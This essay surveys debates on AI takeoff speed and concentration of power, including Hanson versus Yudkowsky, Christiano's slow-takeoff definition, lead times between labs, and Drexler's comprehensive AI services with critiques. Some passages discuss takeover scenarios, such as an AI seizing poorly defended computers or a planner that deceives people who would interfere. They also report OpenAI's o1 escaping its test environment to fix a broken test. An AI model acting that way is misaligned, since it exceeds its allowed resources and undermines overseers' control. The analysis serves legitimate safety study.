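Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools to help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computer tools to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext,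 email and video conferencing. The team worked on its tools for years, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a look at today's software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not change the toolmakers' brains, whereas an AI could redesign the system it uses to find new insights. He argued that an AI that was too weak would fail to improve itself, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain, but that above some threshold its intelligence would grow rapidly.

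His main precedent for a sudden lead is the step from ape to human. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet humans dominate them completely, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. If a fairly small biological change could produce that gap, a fairly small change in an AI's design might too.

Hanson replied to this in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), where he attributes human success to culture. He argues that language let people pass on knowledge more precisely, and that free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, so a small change could have had enormous effects without giving humans a powerful new way of thinking.

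This seems a plausible account of human evolution, but one species still crossed the threshold first and left the others behind. Hanson accepts that chimpanzees couldn't copy humans or work alongside them well enough to share the gains. His case against a single winner therefore depends on AI developers being more like neighbouring farmers than like different species.

Hanson relies here on the two largest shifts in economic growth, the farming and industrial revolutions. He says growth suddenly sped up about a hundredfold around the time farming began. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a reader objects that estimates of ancient populations are too poor to support such figures. Hanson replies that a threefold error would matter little, which is fair for a hundredfold change. In both revolutions, people who adopted the new methods second still gained a great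 deal. Hanson thinks this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily between competitors, partly through shared standards.

Hanson also argued that one competitor's lead grows if each win makes the next more likely, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to seize a resource can defend it easily. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other, own shares in each other or buy from each other. Yudkowsky agreed with all of these conditions and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thinks recursivity explains why human brains came to dominate and Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools to improve its own work, did not. Hanson saw no reason why AIs should benefit from it more than a team of human toolmakers would.

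By 2011 Hanson had narrowed the dispute to how powerful the undiscovered insights into building a thinking system are. If a few very powerful ones remain, the team that finds one could use it to find the next before all its rivals combined could. Hanson expected many small ones. He pointed out that most of the value of innovation comes from small improvements, and that AI had usually advanced when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods on a larger scale.

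The history of AI since then partly supports both of them. The transformer was one architectural idea, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was the largest single source of efficiency gains in language models between 2012 and 2023, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But Google researchers published the idea, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it, which is the kind of leak Hanson had in mind. Such leaks may become rarer, since Anthropic has refused to publish details of what is speeding up its research.

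The likely leader has also changed. Hanson doubts a scenario in which a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, pulls ahead (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). According to Chan and colleagues, the companies now trying to automate AI research are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. One of these companies could pull ahead without a miraculous insight.

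### How much a lead of four months is worth

Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. In *Superintelligence* he argued that a fast takeoff makes this more likely, because competing projects are often only months or a few years apart. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that a mind more powerful than any other might still leave people alone, depending on its goals.

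Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, in which each doubling of software efficiency is shorter than the last, can show how a fixed lead gains in importance. Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path four months later. If progress stayed at the starting pace of 4.5 months per doubling, the leader's software would always be 2^(4 ÷ 4.5), or about 1.9 times, as efficient as the rival's. With acceleration, the gap widens:

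| Months since the leader started | Leader's efficiency, compared with the start | Rival's efficiency | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 | 8 times | 3.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 14.1 | 32 times | 7.0 times | 4.6 times |
| 16.1 | 128 times | 14 times | 9.4 times |
| 17.3 | 512 times | 22 times | 23 times |

In the last row the rival is still four months behind, but at the constant pace it would have needed about 20 months to catch up. A rival that started seven months late would face a 68-fold gap. Ord expects the same effect and warns that it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If progress were slowing instead, a four-month lead would matter less as each doubling took longer.

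A 23-fold advantage in efficiency lets the leader run 23 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, so a rival with far more chips could make up part of the gap. The gap would also be temporary if software efficiency reached a limit. If that limit were 512-fold, the rival would reach it in month 21 and catch up, so the leader would have about four months to make its advantage permanent. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

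Chan and colleagues worry that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals might act first to prevent this. They add that the time needed for scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation could keep a state from gaining such a lead, and that a capability gives the leader less of an advantage if it spreads quickly to other developers.

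### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, continued Hanson's case for gradual change. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. A slow takeoff by this definition would still be the fastest economic change in history, and it could easily fall within Bostrom's "moderate" category.

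Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that this is the more likely course:

1. Building a slightly worse version of AGI is easier than building AGI, so somebody will do it first.
2. The slightly worse version would already transform the world. It would bring economic growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the better one.
3. AGI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

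The argument applies to the concentration of power as well as the speed of AI progress. If many companies and governments already had strong AI, the developer of the first AGI would have less of an advantage over them.

A simple calculation shows what the definition requires. Suppose that AI's output is added to an economy that otherwise stays at 100, and that AI's output grows by the same multiple every year:

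| Yearly growth of AI's output | Total output when the first one-year doubling begins | Total output four years earlier | Growth over those four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 300 | 105 | 2.9 times, so takeoff is slow |
| 3 times | 200 | 101 | 1.98 times, on the boundary |
| 4 times | 150 | 100 | 1.5 times, so takeoff is fast |

Takeoff is slow if AI's output grows less than about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the revenue of individual AI companies grows about threefold a year, although revenue is only a rough measure of what AI adds to the economy.

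Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A later comment, apparently by Christiano, under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises this to 40 or 50%, partly because AI's output seemed to be growing more than threefold a year. Nearly all of that probability is on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. The comment gives less than 10% to the sort of sudden leap that Yudkowsky's side expects.

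Yudkowsky disputes the second step of Christiano's argument, that a slightly worse version would be almost as useful. In 2008 he gave the example of Fermi's nuclear pile, which could sustain a chain reaction with 57 layers but not with 56. In his later exchange with Christiano, he granted that an almost-critical pile had existed an hour earlier, but said it produced hardly any power. Likewise, the Wright brothers' early prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew a little slower. He thinks the economy could still be growing at an ordinary rate when an AI became powerful enough to kill everyone. Slow adoption could also keep growth low. If regulation kept AI out of most industries, output might not double in four years however capable the systems became.

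One reader's comment on the 2008 post points out that Fermi could calculate in advance how many neutrons each layer would add, while nobody had a similar model for AI, which weakens the comparison. The growth models described earlier now supply a threshold, but in those models progress above it speeds up gradually. A sudden leap would need either much higher returns or a large new insight of the kind Hanson doubts.

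Current AI also seems less like a nearly critical nuclear pile than Yudkowsky's comparison requires, because people already pay for imperfect models. Christiano's second step is holding up well for commercial value, but it's harder to say whether it will hold for military power or for AI research done without people.

### Leads between developers

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No other model has led as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run. The median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

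Scores from Epoch AI for some of the strongest models of late 2025 and early 2026 show how small the differences were:

| Model | Company | Release | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 150.2–162.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 152.4–163.1 |
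| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |

Each model scored less than two points above the previous one, and the uncertainty ranges are more than ten points wide, so some changes of lead may be noise. OpenAI also overtook its own model between March and April. If the count of 17 includes cases like that, the lead passed from one company to another fewer than 17 times. Neither point changes the general picture of close competition.

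Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put their average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in a study from October 2025. The gap in capability was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. By that comparison, the lag looks about twice as long as four months.

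The lead of one country over another has been much steadier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Competition can therefore keep any one American company from dominating the others while the United States stays ahead.

These figures fit Hanson's expectation that information leaks and leads stay short. They count against the idea that one large insight had already given some developer a lead that rivals couldn't close. But they come from years in which people did most of the research and the leading companies were growing in similar ways. If progress became ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at the old pace. We can't infer from how close the race has been whether rivals would start to automate their research within weeks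 of each other, or whether the first to do so would pull away.

The index also depends on what companies let outsiders test. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the relevant systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. The unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic are an example of such internal systems. A company that keeps its best research tools for its own staff resembles UberTool more closely than Engelbart's team did, and competitors can learn much less from a model they can't use. However, a company that withholds its best model gives up some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

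An internal lead could therefore be longer than the public one, or shorter if several companies are holding back similar systems. Assessments of OpenAI and Google DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic would help show whether the leading companies are speeding up together.

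## Drexler's comprehensive AI services as the alternative to a single agent

One company could pull far ahead of its rivals without owning a unified superintelligent agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI could match and then exceed human ability as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, published the report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Drexler had written it over the previous two years as a series of shared documents, largely in response to debates among AI safety researchers.

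Drexler's model describes the kind of system that would do the work but does not specify who would own the services. He considers it compatible with many developers or only a few, and he accepts that faster progress could strongly concentrate capabilities.

### Superintelligence as a rational agent

Drexler rejects the usual picture of superintelligence, in which one system plans and acts in the world to reach its own goal and rewrites itself to become more capable. Almost any long-range goal would give such a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, and people might have only one chance to give it the right goal.

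He traces this picture to an idealised model of human decision makers. Researchers took out human emotions and values but kept the role that a mind plays in a person. In his view they also kept some assumptions from biology that don't apply to engineered systems:

| | Animals and people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Source of new individuals | Birth and growth | Copying files |
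| Source of learning | The individual's own experience | Pooled training data |
| Changing itself | Necessary | Optional |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting in the world | Necessary | Optional |

Many people in AI safety assumed that a group of highly rational AI systems would amount to one agent with one goal. They based this on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising some utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score.

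Drexler replies that the conditions are very easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once. Rational agents also need not form a rational group. Suppose two companies each earn 5 if neither advertises and 3 if both do. If only one advertises, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Each company earns more by advertising whatever the other does, so both advertise and earn 3, although a single owner of the two would never advertise. A client can also ask one AI service to criticise another's proposal, which would achieve little if the two were one agent.

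This shows that a group of AI systems doesn't have to merge into one agent, but it doesn't rule out that some groups will. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a single agent and that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident.

### What counts as a service

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Drexler describes services as typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his main example, a translation system could know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, and use all of it to translate a chemistry textbook well. The task ends when the system has produced the text, and more power or computers would not help with it. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described such a system as a mathematical function that takes in one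 string of characters and produces another, and he would call it superintelligent but not an agent.

Drexler thinks that stronger optimisation makes AI safer when its task is limited, contrary to a common worry. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because engineers who improve a machine for one purpose remove whatever doesn't serve it. Drexler writes that optimised components of AI development systems "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", since penalising a component for using computing power also pushes out abilities it doesn't need.

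The argument depends on developers setting a limited task and penalising the use of resources. It does not show that a system would be safe if someone optimised it to make as much money as possible, with no end date.

### How the explosion argument changes

Developing a new service takes several kinds of work. Somebody has to understand the request, propose a design, build and test a system, watch how it performs, and upgrade it. Each is a task with a result and a budget, so developers can automate them one at a time. When Drexler was writing, researchers had already used AI to find better designs for neural networks and better training settings, although people still chose the range of options to search. He argues that this leads to full automation:

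1. If AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate or speed up all human tasks.
2. The AI research tasks that AI can't yet do are human tasks.
3. AI will therefore come to automate or speed up all of AI research.

Drexler's argument depends almost entirely on its first step. He offers that step as a hypothesis for people who take advanced AI seriously, and doesn't try to prove it. The weak-link arguments about research tasks that stay hard to automate challenge this step.

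Recursive improvement doesn't require any system to rewrite itself. Suppose one service searches for better training methods, another tests them, and a third trains new models. The search service finds a method that cuts training costs by a fifth, and the testing service confirms the result. The training service then uses the method to produce a better search service, and the developers replace the old one with it. Each service stays fixed while it works. The improvements go into a shared stock of methods and software, and people can inspect them at every handover.

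Good's original argument requires only that machines design better machines. Drexler thinks later authors wrongly assumed that the designer had to be an agent that transforms itself. In his view, this assumption made an intelligence explosion seem to depend on an unexplained breakthrough, which encouraged complacency among people who doubted the breakthrough would come. He cites Chollet's 2017 essay as an example.

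The mathematics of the growth models is the same whether one agent or thousands of services supply the research labour. In both cases, progress would speed up only if r were above 1. Drexler gives no equation and says only that the pace could have no obvious limit while remaining easy to control.

Drexler is confident about control because he separates basic research from applications. A better algorithm doesn't act on the world by itself, so he thinks people could let the inner loop of basic research run largely unsupervised without much danger. Applications need far more human guidance, but he doesn't expect providing it to put careful developers at a disadvantage, because finding out what people want is part of making a useful product.

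He also argues that a self-improving agent would arrive late. A system able to turn itself into a superintelligence would first have to be excellent at AI development, and its developers would already have used weaker versions for ordinary research. The agent would therefore appear in a world that already had powerful AI services, much as Christiano expects AGI to arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed. Drexler sees no practical reason to put those development skills inside one opaque agent, where they would be harder to test.

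### Developing a drug with services

In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler gives drug development as an example of a task that suits an organised group of AI systems, because it combines many skills over a long time. In *The Platform*, he divides such projects into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. The invented example below follows those stages. A health agency wants a drug for an infection that resists existing antibiotics, and sets aside $300 million and four years for the project.

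| Stage | What AI services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Ask about patients, price and acceptable side effects, then draft a brief | Whether the brief and budget are right |
| Design | Several systems propose molecules, and separate critics look for toxicity and other flaws | Which five of the shortlisted molecules to test |
| Development | Plan laboratory tests, run the equipment and analyse the results | Whether to begin trials in people |
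| Production | Design a factory process and compare its cost with alternatives | Which process to pay for |
| Deployment | Plan the distribution and advise doctors on doses | Who gets the drug first |
| Adaptation | Watch for side effects and propose changes | Whether to change the dose or withdraw the drug |

None of these services has the goal of curing the disease. The systems that propose molecules stop when they deliver their lists, and developers can train the critics solely to find faults.

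Suppose the shortlist includes one molecule that cures 95% of patients but damages the kidneys of 2%, and another that cures 85% and harms almost nobody. An agent told to maximise human health would need a formula for weighing those outcomes, and somebody would have to get it right beforehand. With services, a panel of doctors and patients can look at both molecules and choose. Drexler argues in one section of the report that people can automate medical research without first defining human welfare.

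The panel's choice means little if the advice is manipulative. Drexler argues that rewarding an adviser whenever clients accept its advice trains it to persuade. Developers could instead reward it for how well each plan would turn out if adopted, which gives it no reason to push one plan over another. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers whose messages are appealing but wrong.

Choosing among options also takes time, which people have in a drug project but not in a car about to crash. Drexler expects AI to take over fast tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, while people keep the strategic ones. In the 2018 talk, he imagined commanders asking for several plans that balanced military effect against civilian deaths and international opinion. He expected commanders to want those choices because they wouldn't give up their power willingly.

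### The C in CAIS and the G in AGI

If no existing service can predict kidney damage, the agency can ask for one. Development services can then gather data, train several models, test them on drugs with known effects, and deliver the best, giving the collection an ability that none of its services had before.

Drexler said in the talk that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", "does the work of the G in AGI". He considers general intelligence an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services has that ability if it includes the service of developing new services, even if no single member can do everything. He avoided "AGI" because people take it to mean an agent. The services are "comprehensive" in the sense that their range keeps growing, though it never literally covers every task.

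Drexler's idea fits Chollet's account of general intelligence better than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. By Chollet's standard, the development process is the intelligent part because it acquires new skills, while the finished translation system has only one. Hendrycks and colleagues score one model at a time against one educated adult.

Drexler says that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. This is true by definition, because "comprehensive" includes whatever the agent could do. But the claim that people can build and coordinate such a collection of services at least as easily as they can build one agent needs evidence, and critics dispute it.

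### Agents as optional products

Many useful services are agents. In the talk, Drexler said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed towards goals, plans its actions and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars fit this description. He accepts that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems, and objects only to treating agents as the main driver of progress. In CAIS, development services build agents for particular jobs, with limits on what the agents may do and for how long.

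Some people expect AGI agents anyway, arguing that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably produce them and that they would be too valuable to resist. Drexler answers that AI can improve without a self-improving agent and that a full range of services would supply the same value. He still thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many dream of doing so.

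### Learning in development and acting in use

Drexler thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence mix up two meanings of intelligence. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new memories, we would still call the expert intelligent.

People learn as they act, but AI developers routinely separate learning from acting. Even a system trained by reinforcement learning receives no rewards once it is in use.

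Drexler's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that send their experience to a central developer. If 100,000 cars share what they encounter, the fleet gathers experience 100,000 times as fast as one car would, and the training cost per car falls by the same factor. If the developer promptly corrects each new error, any particular car has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one that meets it. A car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't compete with the fleet.

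This separation matters for safety because developers can test a fixed system before releasing it. A system that keeps learning as it acts may no longer be the one they tested. Hendrycks and colleagues count a lack of long-term memory storage against a model, but Drexler would see it as a feature developers may want to keep.

### Safety and the risks that remain

Drexler doesn't expect anyone to fully understand what happens inside a neural network, but he thinks people can control a system of opaque parts by controlling what passes between them. Developers can limit the information a component receives, the memory it keeps and the computing power it uses, and they can monitor which services it calls on. A system that organises food production would normally use cooking and delivery services, but a request for help making neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

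Developers can also have some services propose solutions while others look for flaws in them, and independent teams can test the results. Drexler thinks a service that predicts what people approve of would be especially useful. Developers could train it on news, fiction, law and other records of how people react to events, and other systems could consult it before acting.

He lists several risks that the model doesn't remove:

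- People could use advanced services to build dangerous, self-modifying agents on purpose. CAIS would make this easier, although the same services could help to contain such agents.
- Criminals and hostile states could use the services to do deliberate harm.
- Legitimate services could destroy jobs and businesses, weaken privacy or upset the military balance.
- Companies could offer services that people welcome but that harm them, such as more addictive games or flattering falsehoods.
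- Services that are harmless separately could interact in ways that amount to a dangerous agent that nobody intended to build.

In Drexler's model, a bounded service gains nothing from seizing resources, but he expects the human organisations that use it to pursue resources and power eagerly. In 2018 he named instability as the greatest AI threat of the next 10 to 20 years, with examples such as automated propaganda, attacks on computer networks, and an arms race that ends in war. He also warned in the report that ordinary AI risks could arrive sooner than people expected, because automated research would speed up everything. For protection, he proposes building strong AI-based security services before any superintelligent agent appears, which would require people to prepare in time.

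### Revisions after large language models

In 2023 Drexler compared the report with what had happened since. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, but language models had turned out very differently from the systems he had imagined. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers still adapted general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so he concluded that general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill.

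Drexler's report had argued that packing general ability into one agent would add great complexity for no benefit. Language models then showed that a single system could have very broad abilities, and Drexler conceded that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. He also decided that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

Language models had gained broad knowledge by predicting text, without first having to act in the world, so Drexler worried less about the need for open-ended trial and error. They could also predict human approval, as he had hoped. But a model without goals of its own could play a character that had them, and so become an agent that pursued them. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be safer or more valuable, and he expected people who misuse AI to be the main threat.

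The essay on open agencies, which he had already written by then, adapts the services model to these systems. Drexler contrasts an agency with a single agent:

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, and likely to include gaining power | People supply them as instructions |
| Plans | Inside the agent and possibly secret | Several models propose them, and independent critics compare them |
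| Actions | The agent carries them out, perhaps against opposition | Different agents carry them out in small steps, with budgets and deadlines |
| Control | People face a powerful system that may deceive them | Independent monitors report back, and people revise the plans |

Drexler accepts that a single agent may be fine for a narrow task such as driving. The table describes roles, and one very capable model could fill any or all of them, as long as the roles stay separate. He has also written about "role architectures", in which language models play different parts in solving one problem.

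In Drexler's 2019 proposal, safety came partly from components that had no abilities outside their task. If the same broadly capable model proposes a plan, criticises it and carries it out, safety depends much more on how developers set up the system around the model. They would have to limit what each copy remembers and whom it can communicate with. They would also have to make the critics different enough from the planners, through training or instructions, that the two don't share the same blind spots.

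*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a sympathetic reader, calls the rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thinking. Drexler returns to the comparison with biology in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025), where he argues that AI systems develop under different pressures from animals. One AI team can adopt another's invention as soon as it appears in a paper or shared code, whereas bats can never inherit the wings of birds. He thinks the default result is "responsive agency", in which systems apply their intelligence when given a task or role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on 27 of his articles, he writes: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." This view of the default is compatible with his earlier warning that some people will build dangerous agents on purpose, because developers can depart from the default.

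## Objections to the services model and how AI has developed since

Drexler claimed that a collection of services could do whatever a single agent could, at least as easily. As soon as he published this claim, critics questioned whether services could compete with agents, and whether services that could compete would stay within their limits. AI has changed enough since 2019 to test some of these arguments.

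### Why users might prefer agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes the best-known case that AI without agency would lose out. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, not to Drexler's report. Karnofsky used the word "tool" for systems like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver to decide. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought that AGI could work as a tool and would be much safer that way.

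Gwern's first argument is economic. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The supervisor may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including slips of the mouse.

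The invented drug project, in which panels of people choose between options that AI services propose, shows how this pressure could grow. Suppose that the work takes 48 months and the panels add 2. Dropping them would save only 4% of the time. If AI later did the same work in 4 months and the panels still took 2, a rival without them would finish in a third less time. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may delay the switch to agents, but expects the pressure to persist.

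The second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find, to within a thousandth, the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. It needs about 1,000 answers if the points are evenly spaced, but only 10 if it can choose each point after seeing the last answer, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. AlphaGo reached professional level by studying human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that, with enough training to learn when not to act, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act.

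These arguments are stronger against Karnofsky's proposal than against Drexler's. Choosing the next example to study is an action, but a program can do it within a fixed budget and then stop. Drexler accepts agents of this kind, and in his model a separate development service could choose the training data. The proof also compares an agent with a tool, so it doesn't settle whether one agent would outperform many. The economic argument is a problem for Drexler too, because the people who make choices between his services take time.

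### One trained system or many parts

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, describes a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, but if the services are weak, they are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Combining weak services is difficult because their errors compound. Suppose a project passes through 20 services, each of which works correctly 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The project succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If other services caught and corrected nine errors in ten, each step would succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole project 90% of the time. Drexler's proposal to have some services criticise others could therefore make imperfect services usable, as long as the critics can recognise the errors.

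That is harder when the error lies in how the parts fit together. Ngo gives the example of writing his own post, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split this work between a service that understood the ideas and another that wrote essays. He also notes that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities into one system, especially one that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do. He thinks this system would be the kind of AGI people already worry about.

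Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected services to arrive first and unified systems to overtake them. Systems built from separate parts usually do better when data and computing power are scarce, but with enough of both, systems trained end to end (as a whole, towards the final result) outperform them, as had already happened in computer vision and language. Shah expected people to use systems built from separate parts for the hardest tasks within reach, replace them with unified ones as computing power grew, and then move on to harder tasks.

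Drexler replied that most skills have little to do with each other. Expertise in organic chemistry hardly helps with ancient Greek, so a network that contained both would still need separate machinery for each, and that machinery would be harder for people to see. He added that services needn't be rigidly separate, since developers can jointly train those that often work together. Shah thought this would lose much of the safety, because people would find it harder to understand what passes between more closely integrated parts. He suspected that skills seem separate only because human minds are limited, but admitted he didn't know how to argue for this.

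The breadth of language models has since given Shah some support, because apparently unrelated skills turned out to have more in common than Drexler had expected. But the same may not hold for every skill, because most of what these models do depends on language.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also seems to favour unified systems in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He finds the same pattern in one field after another over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it. The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.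 Sutton concludes that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

However, Sutton's essay is about how to build a system and does not discuss whether to build one or many. AlphaGo used search and learning, yet it could only play Go. Developers could use the same methods to produce thousands of specialised services. The lesson does count against divisions of labour that people design by hand. Ngo makes this point about Drexler's model, which needs every service to have a task that people recognise. The most effective division might be one that no person would think of or understand. If a service could be any part that does useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and knowing that a system is a collection of services would not help anyone judge its safety.

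### Whether services stay within their limits

Somebody or something has to coordinate the services. Ngo thinks an overseer service able to combine the others for any task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out complex plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well. The dispute would then return to whether the divided version could compete.

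Shah suggested one such division. A planning service could spend an hour producing a plan, and another service could carry out the next step of whatever plan it received. Both would be bounded, but together they could handle long tasks. Shah at first said that this combination would have no reason to gather power or deceive people, but he withdrew the claim after a critic asked about a plan to cure cancer. A planner that stopped after an hour could still produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone likely to interfere.

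Even so, Shah thought that a dangerous plan would be easier to deal with than a dangerous agent. This seems right because people and other services can read a plan before anyone acts on it, whereas an agent may hide its plans. But the advantage disappears if companies stop reading plans to save time, as Gwern's economic argument suggests they might.

Ngo expects a similar change at the top of companies. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way other AI systems carry it out, the company has little reason to keep one. The company might then combine these AI services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no end date. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Shah thought people would keep making the important decisions for a long time, since an executive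 who only has to check an AI's proposals wouldn't slow a company much. Ngo replied that the AI would then be the real chief executive, and the person would be more like a board of directors.

Training could also push services past their limits without their owners deciding to do so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whatever the developers intended. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. The incident is not evidence of a long-term goal, because o1 was still working on its assigned task. But a service in Drexler's sense has limited resources as well as a limited task, and o1 went beyond the resources it was given.

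### If somebody builds an agent anyway

The blogger Scott Alexander found much of Drexler's model persuasive. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2019) compares services with machines such as the car, the crane and the gun, which people could build separately, whereas evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body. But Alexander thought services would be less effective than the superintelligent agent Bostrom had described, which suggested that there would eventually be pressure to build the agent. He didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

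Alexander also asked how services would handle tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People use common sense for this, which may come from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that some tasks need broad knowledge and the ability to learn on the job, but thinks that a system with both could still be a service. Alexander remained unsure, partly because human thinking itself involves constant choices about what to look at and whom to ask.

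Drexler proposes having services ready to detect and contain a hostile agent. This requires powerful services to exist for some time before powerful agents do. The critic who questioned Shah's planner also asked why there would be such a period, since anyone could connect a planner to a system that carries out plans, or hire development services to design an agent, as soon as the services existed. Shah thought there might be a delay because the AI methods of the time produced systems that optimised over short periods, so long-range planning would be hard.

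Events since then have weakened that reply. Within a few years, companies turned language models into working agents by adding ordinary software around them, and in 2023 Drexler concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. Today's agents still manage long projects badly, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they had agents write research papers, so there may be some delay. But the same models power both the agents and any services meant to contain them, which leaves less time to prepare defences than Drexler's plan assumes.

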